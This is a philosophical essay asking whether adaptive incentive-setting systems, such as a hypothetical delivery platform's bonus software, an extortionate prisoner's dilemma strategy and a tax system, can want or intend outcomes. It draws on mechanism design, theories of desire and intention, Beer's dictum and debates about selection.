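# Can a system that designs incentives want something? Intent in adaptive systems

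## Systems that set the terms on which others choose

An incentive designer is any system, person or institution that sets the rewards and penalties attached to others' choices. A legislature does this with a tax schedule, an employer does it with a bonus, and software can do it without anyone reviewing each change. The term does not imply a mind, but people easily fall into describing such systems as if they had one, saying that the tax code wants couples to marry or that the app wants drivers out on a Friday night. Whether such statements can be literally true depends on what it means to want or intend something, a question that philosophers, economists, biologists and game theorists have all addressed.

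An imaginary delivery platform has 1,000 riders, who log on when they like. Each week its software splits them at random into two halves and offers each half a different bonus scheme. It keeps the scheme that produces more completed deliveries and tests it the next week against a slightly altered copy. After a year, the riders are working longer evenings. Customers order more at dinner time, so schemes that happened to pay for late hours produced more deliveries and were kept. No manager chose longer evenings, and the program doesn't mention them. But the change was hardly an accident, since a second year with different riders would probably go the same way. This leaves open whether anything wanted the riders to work late.

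Real platforms run similar procedures. Sinchaisri's *Designing and Sequencing Incentives for Gig Economy Workers* reports a two-month experiment with a large Thai food-delivery firm in which each of 30 regions cycled through weekly contracts. The contracts paid either for hours online or for completed orders, and either reset every day or rewarded a streak over several days. Guarantees tied to hours generally bought riders' time more cheaply than bonuses for orders, though the ranking varied between markets and between more and less active riders. Riders also responded differently to the same contract depending on which one they had faced the week before. If that holds for the invented platform too, the scheme that performs best in week 30 does so among riders whose habits the earlier schemes have already shaped. The large difference is that in Thailand a researcher and a firm planned the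 rotation and studied the results, whereas the invented software acts on its count without anyone reading it.

### Incentives and mechanism design

An incentive is a feature of someone's situation that gives them a reason, by their own standards, to choose one thing over another. It can be unintended. The Nobel Prize Committee, in *Leonid Hurwicz, Eric S. Maskin and Roger B. Myerson* (2007), mentions well-insured workers who claim to be sick to reduce their workload. The insurer presumably did not intend to encourage this.

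Mechanism design is the branch of economics that studies how to design incentives. Most economic theory takes institutions as given and predicts their outcomes. Maskin (2007), in *Mechanism Design*, describes starting instead with a desired outcome and asking whether any set of rules would produce it. In an interview with Serious Science, he gives the example of improving a city's traffic by banning cars, charging drivers according to where they go, raising the tax on petrol, or combining several such measures. The goal comes from outside the theory. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Press release* (2007), which announced the economics prize for Hurwicz, Maskin and Myerson, lists both social welfare and private profit as goals that a mechanism might serve.

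A designer sets the rules, people pursue their own ends within them, and the designer judges the result against an objective. The designer is usually a government for public goods and the seller for an auction. For a national election, it may be the framers of a constitution, who may have died long before the vote. When a home buyer and a builder negotiate a contract, they design the rules that bind them both.

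In Maskin's worked example, an energy authority must pick one fuel for two consumers, Alice, who cares about convenience, and Bob, who cares about safety. Their rankings of the fuels depend on whether they give more weight to the present or to the future.

| | Alice, best to worst | Bob, best to worst |
|---|---|---|
| State 1: the present matters more | gas, oil, coal, nuclear | nuclear, oil, coal, gas |
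| State 2: the future matters more | nuclear, gas, coal, oil | oil, gas, coal, nuclear |

The authority would like both of them to get their first or second choice, which means oil in state 1 and gas in state 2. Alice and Bob know which state they are in, but the authority does not. It could ask them, and toss a coin between oil and gas if they disagree. But Alice prefers gas to oil in both states, so she will always report state 2, and Bob prefers oil to gas in both, so he will always report state 1. The authority will therefore toss the coin every time.

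A better mechanism has Alice choose "top" or "bottom" while Bob simultaneously chooses "left" or "right". Top and left give oil, top and right give coal, bottom and left give nuclear power, and bottom and right give gas. In state 1, Bob does better with left whatever Alice does, and Alice, expecting left, picks top because she prefers oil to nuclear power. In state 2, Alice does better with bottom whatever Bob does, and Bob, expecting bottom, picks right because he prefers gas to nuclear power. The authority gets oil in state 1 and gas in state 2, as it wanted, without ever learning which state holds, and neither consumer considers the authority's goal.

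The authority clearly has an aim here. But the aim is not part of the grid of four fuels, and the same grid would have produced the same results if someone had drawn it up by accident. A set of rules can therefore reliably lead people to an outcome whether or not anyone wanted it.

### The fixed strategy and the tax system

Two more cases resemble the delivery platform. The first comes from the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, studied the version in which the same two players meet repeatedly. They found rules that let one player tie the two long-run scores together in a lopsided proportion of her choice.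 Such a rule is a fixed list of how often to cooperate after each possible result of the previous round. An opponent who cares only about his own score does best by cooperating fully, which raises her score more than his. She can then, as Press and Dyson put it, "go to lunch leaving her fixed strategy mindlessly in place". She must leave him part of the gain, because otherwise he would have no reason to cooperate.

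In the tax system, a legislature sets an income tax schedule for people who adjust their work to it. Bastani and Lundberg (2017), in *Political preferences for redistribution in Sweden*, describe the standard theory in terms of mechanism design. The government tries to maximise a weighted sum of everyone's wellbeing within its budget. It cannot tax each person according to their talents, so it publishes a schedule, and each person can choose any point on it by earning more or less. If the government lowers taxes on low earners, some high earners gain a reason to earn less and be taxed more lightly, which shrinks the tax base. Economists can also work backwards from the tax rates to infer the system's welfare weights, the value it implicitly places on money for people at each income. Whether anyone holds these values is less clear than in Maskin's example, because real schedules result from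 elections, bargains and old compromises. Bastani and Lundberg allow that actual policy may not result from perfect optimisation.

### Steering through other people's choices

A heater warms a room by acting directly on the air, but an incentive designer has to act through other people's choices. A bonus for evening deliveries puts riders on the road only if some of them would rather have the money than an evening at home, so the riders' own wants help produce the outcome.

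The designer's success therefore depends on how people respond, and they may respond poorly. A research brief in the UCLA Anderson Review describes delivery drivers who accept evening tasks more slowly than daytime ones, and reports that platforms must raise pay in ever larger steps to get the same improvement. Evening work competes with dinner, family and rest. (The invented platform counts deliveries and ignores what the bonuses cost, which is one reason its evenings could lengthen so freely.) Sometimes no set of rules can produce the outcome the designer wants. Maskin alters the energy example so that the authority wants oil in state 1 and nuclear power in state 2, but the only difference in tastes between the states is that Alice prefers nuclear power to coal in state 2. Any pair of choices that settled on oil in state 1 would still settle on oil in state 2, because neither consumer has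 gained a reason to move away from it, so no mechanism can deliver what the authority wants in both states.

Dependence on others also makes it harder to tell whose purposes are at work. An outcome that comes about reliably despite disturbances is ordinarily a fair sign that something is pursuing it. With an incentive designer, however, the people who respond to the incentives may be the only ones pursuing it. If a bridge closes, for example, a delivery platform's riders find another route and the deliveries still arrive, so from a distance the platform itself seems to have overcome the obstacle.

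The respondents need not have wants in any rich sense, though. In Press and Dyson's *On "Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Contains Strategies That Dominate Any Evolutionary Opponent"* (2012), an online exchange about the paper, Press compares the fixed strategy to laboratory experiments in which people steer the evolution of microbes by repeatedly adjusting their environment. The evolutionary game theorists Karl Sigmund and Martin Nowak reply that evolution requires a population, and that the yielding players in the paper "don't evolve but adapt". Either way, the designer needs respondents that shift towards whatever is rewarded. In the tax system and on the platform, people shift because of what they want.

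### What might do the wanting

The question "Did the platform want this?" is poorly posed because "the platform" could mean the rule in force at a given moment, whatever process adjusts that rule, the people who built or run the system, or the collective those people form, such as a company or a legislature. Some philosophers think such a collective can have aims that none of its members has.

| | Rule | Process that adjusts it | People | Collective |
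|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed strategy | the list of responses | none | the player who set it and left | none |
| Tax system | the schedule | amendment and repeal | legislators and officials | the legislature |
| Delivery platform | this week's bonus scheme | the weekly comparison | managers and engineers | the company |

The fixed strategy is the simplest of these cases. Only the rule and one person could have the intent, and the person may be absent while the rule operates. Even that person need not intend extortion, since a player who stumbled on an extortionate strategy and used it in ignorance would collect the same lopsided winnings. Press recalls that the extortionate strategies had been part of the mathematics since the game was first defined, and that he was looking for something else when he started on the work that led to them. His computer program kept crashing on cases in which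 a player's strategy makes no difference to that player's own score, and the general equations that Dyson then worked out revealed the extortionate strategies too.

Real organisations are messier and can contain several adjusting processes that work against each other. DoorDash, an American delivery company, describes on its engineering blog how one system assigned orders and another managed the supply of couriers, with little coordination between them. On a Friday evening in San Francisco, the assignment system "might want to keep a high batch rate", meaning that it would often group orders together. This slowed deliveries, which could lead the supply system to bring in more couriers at extra cost. The engineers probably use "want" only for convenience. If the word were meant literally, either the company would have two conflicting wants, or each system would have its own and the company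 would have neither.

In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that there is no neutral way to settle such matters. They work in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn from rewards. In their view, a verdict about agency always depends on a reference frame, a set of prior choices about where the system's boundary runs, which variables matter, what counts as a goal and what counts as adapting. A thermostat stuck at 20 degrees, for example, can pass for a device whose goal is 20 degrees. The delivery platform illustrates their point about adapting. Its bonuses change every week in response to feedback, so it looks adaptive, but the procedure that changes them, "keep whichever scheme had more deliveries", stays the same all year. Abel and colleagues leave open how to choose a frame, and one can accept their argument without treating every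 frame as equally good. Their argument does rule out a verdict on "the system" from someone who has not specified which system they mean.

This section also distinguishes five terms. An effect is anything a process brings about, such as the longer evenings that result from the weekly comparison. A function is the effect that explains why a thing is there or why it stays. If a bonus scheme survives because it yields deliveries, its function is to yield deliveries. A goal is an outcome that a system tends to reach from varied starting points and despite disturbances. A want, or desire, is a state of a system that favours an outcome, but what else it requires is disputed. Intent is bringing about an outcome as an end or as a means to an end, and not merely as a side effect, foreseen or not.

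### Two opposed answers

Some people hold that whatever selects must have an aim, because keeping some things and discarding others takes a criterion. On this view, the platform's software, however crude, already favours an outcome, since it ranks more deliveries above fewer and keeps the scheme that produces more. The philosopher Daniel Dennett has defended a related view about evolution. According to *Natural Selection and Dennett's Stances* (von Bülow, 2014), he holds that one can fully understand natural selection only from the intentional stance, that is, by treating "Mother Nature" as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. A more cautious position claims purposes without claiming minds. *Teleological Explanations and Selective Mechanisms* (González de Prado and Saborido) uses a general notion of selection to make sense of explanations by purpose, in biology and outside it. Even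 on the bolder view, the software favours deliveries, and it would take a further argument to show that it also favours late evenings.

The rival answer is that feedback and selection explain everything that happened, so a want would add nothing. Schemes varied, those with more deliveries stayed, and the evenings grew longer. The psychologist B. F. Skinner gave this position its classic form in *Selection by Consequences* (1981), where he treated selection as a distinct kind of causation, found "only in living things, or in machines made by living things". He also wrote that "the concept of purpose has been replaced by that of selection", a line reproduced in the B. F. Skinner Foundation's *Upon Further Reflection. Chapter 1* (2020). *Adaptation, Teleology, and Selection by Consequences* defends the claim that selection processes are neither mechanistic nor teleological. If so, blind mechanism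 and real purpose are not the only options. Von Bülow agrees with Dennett that physics alone misses the pattern in natural selection, but he objects that Mother Nature's supposed beliefs add nothing to the explanation, and he proposes a plainer way of describing selection.

Skinner thought that selection by consequences shapes and maintains what individual people do, as well as shaping species. Anyone who uses the idea to dismiss the platform's wants therefore has to decide what to say about the riders' wants, because their late-evening work was also shaped by what paid.

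## What it takes to want or to intend something

The riders' late shifts and the platform's bonus schemes both came about because they were profitable. Yet nearly everyone would say the riders want the money, and far fewer would say the software wants anything. Philosophers disagree about what the riders have that makes them capable of wanting. A rider who wants soup tends to go and get some, enjoy the prospect of it, think it would be good to have, and keep thinking about it until she has eaten. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) sorts the main theories of desire by which of these effects they take to be the desire itself.

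### Theories of desire

The most widely held theory of desire, in its simplest form, is that to desire an outcome is to be disposed to act so as to bring it about. A rider can have this disposition without acting on it, so she can want soup while she is asleep. By this definition, a thermostat set to 20 degrees also has a desire, because it turns the heater on whenever the room is colder than that. But the simple theory also attributes to people desires they don't have. A woman with a stutter is disposed to act in ways that produce stuttering, but she doesn't want to stutter. The simple theory would likewise imply that the delivery platform wants late evenings, since it reliably brings them about.

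The philosopher Michael Smith defends a version in which to desire an outcome is to be disposed to take whatever actions one believes are likely to bring it about. The woman with the stutter has no such disposition. Nor does the thermostat, on most views of what a belief is. If someone opens a window in January, the thermostat will run the heater all night, because that is its only response and it has no beliefs about other ways to warm a room. The delivery platform is a less clear case, because keeping the scheme that had more deliveries looks a little like acting on a belief about means. But the software can only compare the schemes it is given. Even if free meals would bring out twice as many riders, it could not test them unless someone included them in a scheme.

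Smith's version also faces counterexamples. Dennis Stampe describes a tennis player who believes that serving in a certain way will make him double-fault (miss both serves and lose the point). The belief makes him so nervous that he serves in just that way. He is disposed to do what he believes will lead to a double fault, but he doesn't want one. Ruth Millikan and David Papineau avoid this result by treating a desire as a state whose function is to produce certain actions, since a belief about serving does not have the function of producing double faults. John McDowell and T. M. Scanlon object instead that judging something to be good or obligatory can also move a person to act. If they are right, being moved to act does not distinguish desires from such judgements, and the appeal to function does not obviously help.

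Galen Strawson tries to separate desire from action altogether. He imagines the Weather Watchers, intelligent creatures rooted to the ground of their planet and deeply interested in the local weather. They have sensations, beliefs and desires, but they are physically incapable of any behaviour and are not even disposed to behave. If this description makes sense, a desire cannot simply be a disposition to act. The example fits Strawson's wider view in *Mental Reality* that all the main candidates for mental phenomena are "in the head".

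A defender of Smith could reply that a Weather Watcher who wants sun would do something about it if it had limbs and knew how. Milligan (2007), in *Whimsical Desires*, sides with Strawson and endorses his restriction on such replies, which is that the conditions that trigger a thing's disposition can't include turning the thing into an agent. Without this restriction, a heap of the chemicals that make up a human body would have a disposition to applaud at the opera, since it would applaud if someone first arranged it into an opera-goer. The restriction also applies to incentive designers. The fixed strategy might try other ways of making its opponent yield if it could think, but that is no reason to say it now wants him to yield.

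Milligan also gives a less exotic case, in which a man hopes that his friend's theory about a strange substance on a distant planet is correct. He can't affect whether it is correct, and the planet doesn't interest him, but he wants the theory to be true because he cares about his friend. Action theorists can answer that this is a wish and not a desire. That answer seems strained when the hope matters so much to him, though it is hard to see how either side could prove that its use of "desire" is the right one.

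On a pleasure-based theory, to desire something is to be disposed to feel pleasure when it seems to be the case and displeasure when it seems not to be. The Weather Watchers can then want sun, and the thermostat wants nothing. Strawson holds a view of this kind, but his story does not establish it. Roughley, in *Wanting and Affect*, agrees that the Weather Watchers defeat the dispositional view but finds little argument in Strawson for connecting desire to pleasure. Carolyn Morillo argues for this connection from neuroscience. She identifies pleasure with the release of dopamine by the brain's reward system, and points out that this release, together with beliefs, causes action. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, rats deprived of their reward systems can still enjoy tastes, which suggests that the pleasure occurs somewhere else. The theory may also be circular. According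 to *Pleasure and Desire*, an article on the Brains blog, most philosophers analyse pleasure as an experience that one wants to have or to continue. Anyone who accepts this analysis can't also define wanting in terms of pleasure.

Good-based theories, which may go back to Socrates, say that to want something is to believe it good. David Lewis argued that this leads to contradictions within standard decision theory, because a rational person revises beliefs and desires in different ways. Stampe and Graham Oddie avoid his argument by saying that the desired thing *appears* good, which is different from being believed good. Someone can believe that a visit to the dentist would be good without finding it at all attractive. On this view, the Weather Watchers want sunshine if it appears good to them. Rats are a problem for good-based theories because they seem to want to get away from cats but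 don't seem to represent anything as good. If rats can want things without representing them as good, perhaps people can too. Scanlon makes the related proposal that a person desires something when her attention keeps returning to apparent reasons in its favour.

The remaining theory is the most favourable to the delivery platform. Schroeder (2006), in *Desire*, lists reward-based learning beside action and pleasure as one of three main answers that naturalistic philosophers have given. In this kind of learning, a signal of success strengthens whatever led up to it, often without the learner noticing. Fred Dretske had argued that desires determine which outcomes drive such learning, and Schroeder turned the idea into a full theory, in which to desire an outcome is to use representations of it to drive reward-based learning. He agrees with Morillo that the dopamine system lies behind the usual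 signs of desire, but he thinks the system itself produces a learning signal and that pleasure is one of the system's effects.

A thermostat fails this test because it never learns. Weather Watchers pass if representations of sunshine drive learning in them, but Strawson doesn't say whether they do. If the platform's weekly count represents deliveries, and if keeping the winning scheme is reward-based learning, then the software wants deliveries without feeling anything, but it doesn't want late evenings, because nothing in it represents them. Both conditions are open to dispute. Schroeder treats desire as a natural kind, something whose real nature science can discover, and his evidence comes from brains. One could accept that evidence and still deny that a weekly comparison of two totals belongs to the same kind.

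Critics, including Michael Bratman, think Schroeder's theory strays too far from what anyone means by desire. It implies that a creature could want sunny days without enjoying them, minding their absence or being moved to do anything about them. Schroeder has to say that ordinary ideas about desire can be wrong, as ordinary ideas about water once were. The answer for the platform probably depends mainly on how much weight to give those ordinary ideas.

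Some philosophers don't choose among these features. They hold a holistic theory, on which a creature desires something if it has enough of the features that usually go with desiring. Functionalists such as Lewis look for an inner state that plays enough of the usual causal roles. Interpretationists such as Donald Davidson and, in his own way, Dennett ask whether the creature's behaviour as a whole makes sense as that of something with desires. Neither group usually says how many features are enough, so the platform, which has perhaps one or two, remains a borderline case.

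### Ends, means and intentions

A rider may want the bonus only because it pays the rent. Philosophers call this an instrumental desire, a desire for something as a means. An intrinsic desire is for something at least partly for its own sake. A person can want the same thing in both ways, as when a father wants his daughter to do well for her sake and also because he sleeps badly when she doesn't. A less familiar kind is the realizer desire, which is for something as an instance of what one wants. If a legislature wants a fair tax system and thinks that higher rates on high incomes are part of what fairness is, it wants those rates as an instance of fairness rather than as a means to it.

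People want many things that they never intend to bring about. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) reports a consensus that intending entails wanting, at least in the thin sense in which someone who reluctantly does her duty wants to do it. Philosophers disagree about what intention adds to wanting.

Elizabeth Anscombe held that an action is intentional if the question "Why?" applies to it, in the sense that asks for the agent's own reason. Suppose a manager raises the Friday bonus. When asked why, she says she wants more riders on the road, and when asked why she wants that, she says dinners are arriving cold. Thompson (1998) notes in *Intention* that such answers reverse the order in which a person reasons from an end to the means. An engineer asked why the software raised the late bonus can say that the scheme had produced more deliveries. This answer gives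 a cause, but it gives the software's own reason only if the software already has an aim that more deliveries would serve.

Anscombe also compares a man shopping from a list with a detective who follows him and writes down what goes into the basket. When list and basket disagree, the detective corrects his list, but the shopper changes what is in the basket. Philosophers call this a difference in direction of fit. A thermostat has both directions, since its thermometer reading changes to match the room, while its dial sets the temperature the room should reach. The platform's delivery count works like the detective's list. Its software has a rule for preferring the larger of two counts, but nothing like a shopper's list that includes "late evenings" or a target number of deliveries. Having a dial is not enough for intention, or thermostats would have intentions. But without such a setting,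 it is harder to say what the platform could be intending.

Bratman thinks of intentions as plans. In his view, an intention controls what a person does, and she does not readily reconsider it but uses it as a starting point for reasoning about means. Someone who intends to visit Rome in May will look for flights and turn down a job that starts in April, even though she has not yet chosen a hotel. Bratman argues that plans are useful because they let people settle things in advance and coordinate with others and with their own later selves. Plans can only do this if they are consistent with each other and with the person's beliefs.

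The fixed strategy resists reconsideration, but it never works out a means to anything and has no other plans it could conflict with. The player who chose it may have had a plan in Bratman's sense. The platform's weekly comparison includes no plan for the next month. A legislature behaves much more like a planner when it passes a tax reform in outline, leaves the details to later bills and rejects amendments that would undermine it. However, its members' plans could also explain this behavior.

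A person can want an outcome, and cause it through that want, without bringing it about intentionally. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a man who intends to shake as a signal to his confederate, and whose intention makes him so nervous that he shakes involuntarily. Similarly, a legislator designing tax incentives might hope that high earners will work less, and be so anxious about it that he misprints a tax rate, which leads them to work less. His desire caused the outcome, but he did not bring it about intentionally.

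### Why a foreseen side effect is not thereby wanted

Jeremy Bentham distinguished intended results from side effects in *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789). A consequence is directly intentional if the prospect of producing it helped cause the person to act. It is obliquely intentional if the person had it in mind and thought it likely, but the prospect of it did not help cause the act. A directly intentional consequence is ultimately intentional if the prospect of it would have been enough to motivate the person by itself, and mediately intentional if it motivated the person only because it would lead to something else.

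Bentham illustrates these distinctions with the death of King William II of England, whom Sir Walter Tyrrel shot on a stag hunt. If Tyrrel never thought of hitting the king, the killing was unintentional. If he aimed at the stag and saw that he was as likely to hit the king as the stag, but shot anyway, the killing was obliquely intentional. If he killed the king out of hatred, the death was his ultimate aim. If he killed him in order to rob the body, the death was a means.

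Bentham counts oblique intention as a kind of intention, while "intent", as defined earlier, covers only the direct kind. Ordinary speech doesn't strictly follow either usage. In a case from Anscombe, a man whose job is to pump water into a house keeps pumping after he realises the water is poisoned. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says he poisons the people in the house intentionally, although he neither intends nor desires to harm them.

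The man expects the deaths, but this only means he believes they will happen, which is not enough for wanting them on any theory of desire. He is not disposed to do whatever would kill them. He need not enjoy the thought of their deaths or see anything good in it, and it need not reinforce anything he does. If the poison were too weak, he would go on pumping as before, whereas a man who wanted them dead would look for something stronger. None of this excuses him, because a person can be to blame for harm he did not want.

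The late evenings on the delivery platform are more than a side effect, because having riders out at dinner time is part of how the winning schemes produce their deliveries. A manager who understood this and raised late pay to get more deliveries would intend the late evenings as a means. The software's bonuses also produce deliveries partly through late evenings, but Bentham's test concerns what leads to the decision. The prospect of late evenings plays no part in the software's decision, which it makes by comparing two totals. The riders' tiredness the next morning is a side effect in either case, since it does nothing for deliveries.

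### Stafford Beer's dictum

Stafford Beer was a British management consultant and a leading figure in cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in machines, living things and organisations. He is known for saying that the purpose of a system is what it does, often shortened to POSIWID. Taken literally, this removes the distinction between a system's purposes and its side effects, so tiring out riders would be as much a purpose of the platform as delivering hot dinners.

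Beer's reason was largely practical. People who run organisations tend to describe them by their good intentions, and a consultant who starts from those descriptions will misunderstand the organisation. In an address at the University of Valladolid, published as *What is cybernetics?* (Beer, 2002), he recommended starting instead from what the system does, which is at least a fact. He also thought there was no point in calling something a system's purpose if the system constantly fails to do it. He located purposes in the observer's description, and Quality Digest quotes him as writing that "a good observer will impute the purpose of the system from its actions". He lived forty miles from a mainline station and concluded that the purpose of the railway was to discourage him from travelling by train, though he admitted that such examples might be absurd. His dictum is about how to describe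 systems, so it need not imply anything about what they want.

Many people use the phrase "the purpose of a system is what it does" to expose hidden motives. In April 2025 the blogger Scott Alexander attacked it with counterexamples. The purpose of a cancer hospital is to cure as many patients as it can, even if it cures only two thirds of them because cancer is hard to cure. The New York bus system emits billions of pounds of carbon dioxide, but its purpose is to move people around.

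In a second post answering his critics, *Highlights From The Comments On POSIWID*, Alexander adds a test based on prediction. If someone offered the hospital a cheap and easy way to cure more patients, the hospital would eventually adopt it. If the cure rate were about to rise to 70 per cent and someone proposed holding it at 66 by getting a doctor to start drinking again, the hospital would fire that person. So "cure as many as possible" predicts what the hospital will do and "cure two thirds" does not. The test relies on circumstances that have not come up, because past results alone fit both hypotheses equally well.

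The counterexamples also count against a weaker reading of the dictum, on which "purpose" means only function. Some of what a system does may be its function, but not all of it is. New York's buses emit carbon dioxide, but the city does not run them for that reason, so emitting it is not their function either.

The most popular defence among Alexander's commenters was more modest. If a system keeps failing at its stated purpose and people leave it unchanged, one should consider whether it has another purpose at which it is succeeding. One commenter illustrates this with a joke about a man who gets another cat from the shelter each time coyotes eat his outdoor cat, until a neighbour remarks that he seems to be feeding shelter cats to coyotes.

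Aashish Reddy develops the defence in *Come On Scott Alexander, Obviously The Purpose Of A System Is Sometimes What It Does*. He concedes the hospital example, because even a perfectly organised hospital could not cure everyone. He thinks the dictum applies where the outcome results from incentives that could have been different. Civil servants may believe that their organisation exists to deliver rapid change, but if it rewards caution and slowness, its purpose is better judged by what it does. Reddy also separates goals, which belong to individuals and depend on their mental states, from purposes, which belong to systems. A thermostat's purpose is to keep a room at a steady temperature, and a wing's purpose is flight, although nobody designed the wing.

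Reddy's restriction makes the dictum much more plausible but less relevant to wanting. If purposes don't depend on mental states, showing that a civil service's purpose is to be slow doesn't show that anyone wants it to be slow. Alexander uses "purpose" to mean a goal that someone is trying to achieve, so he and Reddy partly disagree about what the word means. He even accepts that it makes sense to talk about the purpose of systems that nobody designed and that contain no people.

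When the people in charge tolerate a known failure for a long time, they can no longer claim that they didn't know, so the failure is at least obliquely intentional in Bentham's sense. Long toleration also makes it more likely that someone with influence benefits from the failure, which is a good reason to investigate. But it does not show that anyone intends the failure as an end or a means, because failures persist for other reasons too. Alexander lists several causes of high house prices in the United States: residents who like quiet suburbs, environmentalists who protect open land, activists who fear gentrification, investors from abroad, people who distrust developers, and homeowners who want their houses to keep their value. Only the last group wants high prices as such, and he thinks it is among the less important. Similarly, he says that some groups in San Francisco build homeless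 shelters while others stop the police from forcing people into them. Both do what they set out to do, but their conflict prolongs homelessness, which neither wants.

Another commenter, Leah Libresco Sargeant, proposes a test based on the Catholic principle of double effect, which concerns acts with both good and bad results. The test is whether the system would happily switch if it could get the good result without the bad one. The hospital would switch. Alexander likes the test but sees a difficulty with organisations. Suppose a charity could help the poor just as much without paying its chief executive. The board, staff and donors would switch but the chief executive wouldn't, and the charity's actions are a compromise between them. The test then gives an answer for each person but possibly none for the charity.

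Suppose the delivery company has read riders' complaints about late nights for three years and has not changed the software. It has clearly accepted the late nights. To show that it wanted them, we would need further evidence, such as its rejection of a scheme that offered the same deliveries at the same cost with earlier finishes. Even then, it might only have been avoiding the trouble of changing the software. The evidence would be stronger if riders began going home earlier, with no loss of deliveries, and the company took steps to keep them out late.

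### The theories applied to the three cases

The table applies the theories to the most promising non-human candidate in each case: the list of responses in the fixed strategy, the legislature as a body in the tax system, and the weekly comparison on the delivery platform. A tax schedule considered apart from the legislature satisfies these theories no better than the list of responses does. The individual players, legislators and managers are people, and they have wants under any of these theories.

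| Theory | Fixed strategy | Tax system | Delivery platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desire as a simple disposition to act | Wants the opponent to yield, if following a list counts as acting | Wants revenue, if a vote is the legislature's own act | Wants deliveries and late evenings alike, because a reliable tendency is enough |
| Desire as a disposition to do what one believes will work (Smith) | No want, because a list has no beliefs | Wants revenue, if a legislature can have beliefs of its own | Wants deliveries only if a stored count can be a belief about which scheme works |
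| Desire as a disposition to feel pleasure (Strawson, Morillo) | No want, because a list feels nothing | No want, if only the members have feelings | No want, if the software feels nothing |
| Desire as something's appearing good (Stampe, Oddie) | No want, because nothing appears any way to a list | Wants revenue only if things can appear good to a body as well as to its members | No want, unless ranking more deliveries above fewer is already a way of seeing them as good |
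| Desire as what drives reward-based learning (Dretske, Schroeder) | No want, because the list never changes | Doubtful, because amendments may reflect bargaining and not learning | Wants deliveries, if the count represents them and keeping the winner is the right kind of learning |
| Intention as a plan (Bratman) | No intention, because a list does no reasoning about means | Intends its reforms, if a body can hold plans that are not just its members' plans | No intention, because the comparison does not reason from ends to means |

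## The argument that selecting requires a criterion

Every week the delivery platform's software keeps one bonus scheme and drops another, and it doesn't do so at random. The argument that this is enough to give the software an aim has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The process reliably keeps some options and drops others.
2. Keeping things for one property, and not for another that always accompanies it, requires a criterion.
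3. A criterion requires something that holds it.
4. Therefore, the selecting process has an aim.

Premise 1 is true of the platform, at least when one scheme is clearly better than the other. When they are nearly equal, chance in the random split will often decide. The premise is less clearly true of the tax system, because one majority may repeal what the last one passed. It is false of the fixed strategy, because an unchanging list of responses doesn't keep or drop anything. Instead, the opponent tries out moves and keeps those that work. So the argument can't show that the fixed strategy has an aim, even if the other premises are true.

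There is also a gap between premises 1 and 2. The winning schemes increased both deliveries and hours on the road. The software reliably kept these schemes, but we can't tell from that whether it kept them for the deliveries, for the hours, or for neither in particular.

### Selection of and selection for

The philosopher of biology Elliott Sober explained the distinction behind premise 2 with a toy. As he describes it in *Natural Selection, Causality, and Laws* (2010), the toy contains balls of three sizes and several disks whose holes get smaller from the top disk to the bottom one. The large balls are red, the medium ones yellow and the small ones green. When someone shakes the toy, only the small balls get through all the disks, so every ball at the bottom is green.

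The balls that reach the bottom are both green and small, so there is selection *of* green balls and of small balls. But there is selection *for* smallness and not for greenness, since the balls got through because of their size. A large green ball would have stuck, and a small red one would have fallen through.

Sober defines the biological version in the same causal way. There is selection for a trait in a population if and only if having the trait causes organisms to reproduce more successfully. Hearts pump blood and make thumping noises, and the two traits always occur together. If animals with hearts replace animals without them, there has been selection of both traits but selection for pumping only, because the noise did not help the animals survive. Biologists have long known that genes close together on a chromosome tend to be inherited together, so selection for one can spread another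 that is useless or even harmful.

We can extend the definition to bonus schemes without referring to an aim, by saying that there is selection for a property if having it causes the software to keep the scheme.

Whether the toy selects for being small or for being large does seem to depend on its user's purposes. Jerry Fodor and Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini, two critics of Sober's account, point out that a person sieving flour wants the smallest pieces, while a person panning for gold wants the largest. Sober agrees. He had stipulated that "the name of the game" was to reach the bottom, and he could have stipulated the opposite. His point was that the toy sorts by size and not by colour, which is true either way. In natural selection nobody needs to stipulate the direction, because some organisms leave descendants and others don't. The platform is similar, because schemes with more deliveries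 survive whatever an onlooker thinks the goal is.

### A mind or a law

The philosopher of mind Fodor and the cognitive scientist Piattelli-Palmarini argued in *What Darwin Got Wrong* (2010) that the theory of natural selection cannot justify the notion of "selection for". Both are atheists and accept that species descend from common ancestors, but they dispute the proposed mechanism.

The argument starts from a fact about language. If a rider takes soup to 12 Mill Lane, and that is the mayor's house, then he takes soup to the mayor's house. But he can *intend* to take soup to 12 Mill Lane without intending to take it to the mayor's house, since he may not know who lives there. Philosophers call expressions like "intends" intensional (with an "s"), meaning that swapping one description of a thing for another can make a true sentence false. "Selects for" is intensional too, although "selects"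 is not.

Fodor's *Against Darwinism* gives an earlier version of the argument, in which a grandmother breeds zinnias to sell at the market. The zinnias that fetch the best prices also happen to have elaborate roots, so whenever she picks one trait she picks the other. She selects for market value and not for roots, because she has money in mind. She may not even know about the roots. Because her aim is money, she would switch to zinnias with short roots if those began to sell better.

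Natural selection has no mind, so something else would have to determine what would happen if two traits that occur together were separated. Fodor could think of only one candidate, a law of nature about which traits outcompete which others. He thinks there are no such laws, because whether a trait helps depends on everything around it. Being green helps an animal on a green background. Being large helps it against some predators but makes it harder to run from others. Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini conclude that, without a mind or a law, the theory can't distinguish the traits that are selected for from those that merely accompany them.

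The polar bear is one of their test cases. Its fur is white and matches its surroundings. On the ice these traits always go together, so it is unclear which one natural selection selected for. A breeder could tell us which one she wanted, but there was no breeder. Steven Poole replies on his blog Unspeak that for a polar bear, being white just *is* matching its surroundings, so the theory doesn't have two traits to distinguish. But the traits seem distinct, since a white bear on bare brown ground is still white but no longer matches its surroundings. If seals fail to notice the bear because it blends in, then blending in helps it catch them, and whiteness helps only because it makes the bear blend in on ice.

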